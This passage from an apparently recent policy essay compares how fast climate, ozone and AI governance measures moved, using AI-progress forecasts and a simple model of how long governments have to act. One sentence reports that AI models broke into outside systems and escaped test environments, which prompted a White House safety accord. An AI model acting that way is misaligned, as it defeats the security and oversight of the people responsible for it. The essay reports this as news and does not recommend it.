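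Governments also started before the science was settled. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compares the climate summits with the AI summits that began in 2023. Perlo points out that governments at the Berlin meeting rejected earlier promises as inadequate years before scientists had a strong consensus. Perlo wants governments to draft an AI agreement while experts still disagree, so that they have a text ready if a severe risk becomes concrete.

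### Why the ozone treaty was quick

The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. It looks faster partly because people usually count from the discovery of the ozone hole. Governments did some useful preparation during those 13 years. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and two months before the news of the hole, governments signed a framework convention in Vienna to which they could attach a protocol.

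The last stage was quick because a few chemical companies made most CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Substitutes were within reach, and the companies already making CFCs were best placed to sell them. American producers also expected stricter rules at home, since an environmental group had sued the government to get them, and they preferred a treaty that would bind their European competitors too. DuPont supported international limits in 1986. American officials calculated that avoiding skin cancers would be worth far more to the country than the substitutes would cost.

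Negotiators asked for little at first. Rich countries had to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and developing countries got ten extra years. The Montreal Protocol could take effect once 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, which took 15 months. After that, a two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without a new round of ratification. By 1992 governments had agreed that rich countries would phase out CFCs completely by 1996.

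AI also has few leading producers, and a company that faces strict rules at home may want its foreign rivals to face them too. But AI lacks the ready substitutes and the simple measure that helped the ozone negotiators. Their rule for tightening limits would be easier to copy. A treaty with a weak first limit and a quick way to strengthen it would suit AI, because nobody can specify in advance what level of the technology is dangerous.

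### How much time forecasters expect

Many forecasts are about automating AI research, because AI that improves its own successors could shorten every later step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects the pace of overall progress to rise more slowly than its researchers' output of code and experiments, because research has other bottlenecks.

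The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative.

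If the pace really has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and if the two matter equally:

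*Speed-up in labour = (speed-up in algorithms)²*

This gives a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises it to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation suggests that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would arrive within a year. But the formula comes from a very simple model, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the gains from compounding.

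METR's report had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every author expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The authors give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

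These forecasts have changed a lot in one year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automating coding, an easier milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November he and his colleagues expected one in 2027. A single heavily redacted report prompted that last change, and the next report could reverse it.

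Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, which suggests that such dates should be moved earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

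Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. OpenAI's target was 18 months away when the company restated it, so multiplying that by the same factor of one to three gives a date between March 2028 and March 2031. This correction is crude, because a rule that worked for short forecasts may not work for longer ones. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, but it came closer than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75.

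Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment yet. That fits the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly but people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. For example, a new drug still has to pass clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

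The argument about institutions gives reason to expect more time before harms that depend on widespread use, such as job losses. It applies much less to a danger that arises inside an AI company, because a developer can use a new model in its own research without waiting for a hospital, a regulator or a customer. The argument about open-ended tasks does apply to that danger, since much research is open-ended. METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it cannot settle whether AI will soon do open-ended ones.

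Automating AI research would not by itself end governments' chance to act, since people might keep control of the resulting systems for years. People might also make an irreversible mistake earlier, with a weaker system. Forecasts of when AI research will be automated are therefore only a rough guide to how long governments have.

### A worked illustration

A simple model shows how much the length of the window matters. Suppose the window is equally likely to close in any year, given that it is still open. Its length then follows an exponential distribution, and if the median length is *m* years, the chance that it outlasts a lag of *L* years is:

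*Chance = 0.5^(L ÷ m)*

The two medians in the table are assumed values for a short and a longer window. The window has about a 16 per cent chance of closing each year under the shorter median and about a 6 per cent chance under the longer one.

| Lag | Climate or ozone example | Median window of 4 years | Median window of 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Ozone hole to Montreal Protocol | 0.71 | 0.89 |
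| 9 years | IPCC to Kyoto Protocol | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 27 years | IPCC to Paris Agreement | 0.01 | 0.21 |

With a median of four years, a process as quick as Montreal would probably finish in time, and one as slow as Kyoto probably would not. With a median of 12 years, a process as slow as Kyoto would have a slightly better than even chance. Cutting a year from any lag multiplies the chance of success by 1.19 with the shorter median, but by only 1.06 with the longer one.

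Both medians would be too long for someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast and thinks the window closes when a superhuman AI researcher arrives. If the median time left is one year, even a two-year lag would have only a one-in-four chance of fitting.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- The chance of closing probably varies from year to year. If the window were certain to last between three and five years, a two-year lag would always fit and a nine-year lag never would, so the model may understate the advantage of fast methods.
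- A signature is not an effect. Kyoto's limits began to apply ten years after governments adopted it.
- Lags can shrink in a crisis, though the same crisis may be a sign that little time is left.
- Policy can lengthen the window. Suppose the median is four years, and after one year governments adopt a measure that halves the yearly risk from then on. The chance of completing a nine-year process doubles, from 0.21 to 0.42.

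The possibility of lengthening the window matters most for planning, because a quick but incomplete measure could give a slower one time to work. A coordinated slowdown by AI companies would be such a measure if it reduced the yearly risk, even if it did nothing to solve the underlying problem.

### How fast AI governance has moved

Scientific assessment has moved faster for AI than it did for climate. Governments commissioned a review of AI risks at their first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The first full International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, came out 14 months later, and a second followed in February 2026. The IPCC took 21 months to produce its first assessment but more than six years for each of the last two. The AI report takes less time because governments do not approve its text line by line. But a government that has not approved a finding can more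 easily dispute it in treaty talks.

A closer counterpart of the IPCC has taken longer to set up. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an intergovernmental commission to build scientific consensus on frontier AI, the most advanced models. It warned that the commission would have little research to draw on and would have to resist political pressure. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members and is supposed to report every year, but it may not prescribe policy. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the resolution that created the panel among many recent UN efforts, most of them reports, principles and meetings.

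Legislation has been slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added duties for companies that build general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. Rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, were due a year later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, partly because technical standards were not ready. With the full delay, they would take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

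California shows that binding rules can come sooner if they require less. In 2024 its governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. A milder law, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, took effect in January 2026, a year after a legislator introduced it. The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, likewise negotiated a binding treaty on AI in only about two years. But the treaty gives each country considerable freedom in how to apply it to private companies, and it exempts national security.

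| Measure | Start | Result | Time | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | September 2026 | Outside auditors due December 2026 | 3 months | No |
| California's transparency law | January 2025 | In effect January 2026 | 1 year | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | First full report January 2025 | 14 months | No |
| Council of Europe treaty | 2022 | Open for signature September 2024 | About 2 years | Yes, for countries that ratify |
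| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | In effect August 2025 | 4 years 4 months | Yes |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027, as proposed | 6 years 8 months | Yes |

The White House accord was the quickest of all. President Trump and executives from six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems or escaped test environments. They called it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

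Five days later Trump announced the leaders of a task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December it agreed with the companies on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

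None of this creates a legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord's text leaves room for future laws, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described it as only a start. Climate policy gives a reason to worry about starting with voluntary commitments. President Clinton's voluntary climate plan of 1993 came nearly three years before the United States supported a binding treaty. If a similar three-year wait began now and the median window were four years, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of the window closing before the wait ended. The accord could shorten that wait if the auditors publish their findings, because legislators would then learn within months whether voluntary controls work.

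On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

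Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight. On 30 November Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. A country that waits for others to agree on principles may have no rules of its own for part of the window.

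Guterres's date is ambitious but has a precedent. A framework agreed in November 2027 would come four years after the Bletchley summit, and governments signed the first climate convention three and a half years after they founded the IPCC. But at the same stage of the climate process, diplomats had already been negotiating that convention for most of a year. The convention also set no binding limits on emissions. A comparable AI framework would give governments a place to negotiate limits but would not yet restrain any developer.

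### Which climate methods fit which window

The same calculation applies to the climate movement's other methods, on the assumption that the AI version of each would take as long as the climate example did.

| Method | Climate example | Lag | Median of 4 years | Median of 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law | Britain's climate act, from draft to passage | 3 years | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| One round of pledge and review | Paris Agreement | 5 years | 0.42 | 0.75 |
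| Lawsuit against a government | Urgenda case, from filing to final ruling | 6 years | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Subsidies that make a technology cheap | Solar power, from the German law to about 2018 | 18 years | 0.04 | 0.35 |

If the window is short, the best candidates are executive orders, agreements among companies and treaties that diplomats have drafted in advance. Such drafts are most useful after a shock. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Several describe the years after 1945 as a brief period when governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed extreme, including international control of all dangerous nuclear work.

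That episode also shows that a quick proposal can fail. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States presented the Baruch Plan for international control to the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. China would probably object in the same way to a draft AI treaty that froze the present ranking of countries. Diplomats who want to use a crisis would therefore have to start before it comes and work out terms that both the United States and China could accept.

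National laws are a reasonable bet with either median, especially if legislators start with disclosure and incident reporting, as California did. Lawsuits and mass movements depend more on having a long time. At PauseAI's reported rate of growth, its marches would take nearly five years to reach 100,000 people, and the organisers would still have to use that turnout to win a law or treaty.

Pledge and review would also be too slow in its climate form. Its rounds are five years apart, so if the median window is shorter than that, governments would have less than an even chance of completing the first one. AI companies release new models several times a year, so governments could shorten the cycle to six months, but they would need evaluators who can test a model in weeks.

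Solar power took longer to become cheap than a short median forecast for AI would probably allow, but software can become cheap faster because it needs no factories. Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse, for example, became cheap within a year, so the lag for safety methods that already work may be a year or two. To prevent loss of control, researchers first have to find a method that stays reliable as models become more capable, and the history of solar power is no guide to how long that will take.
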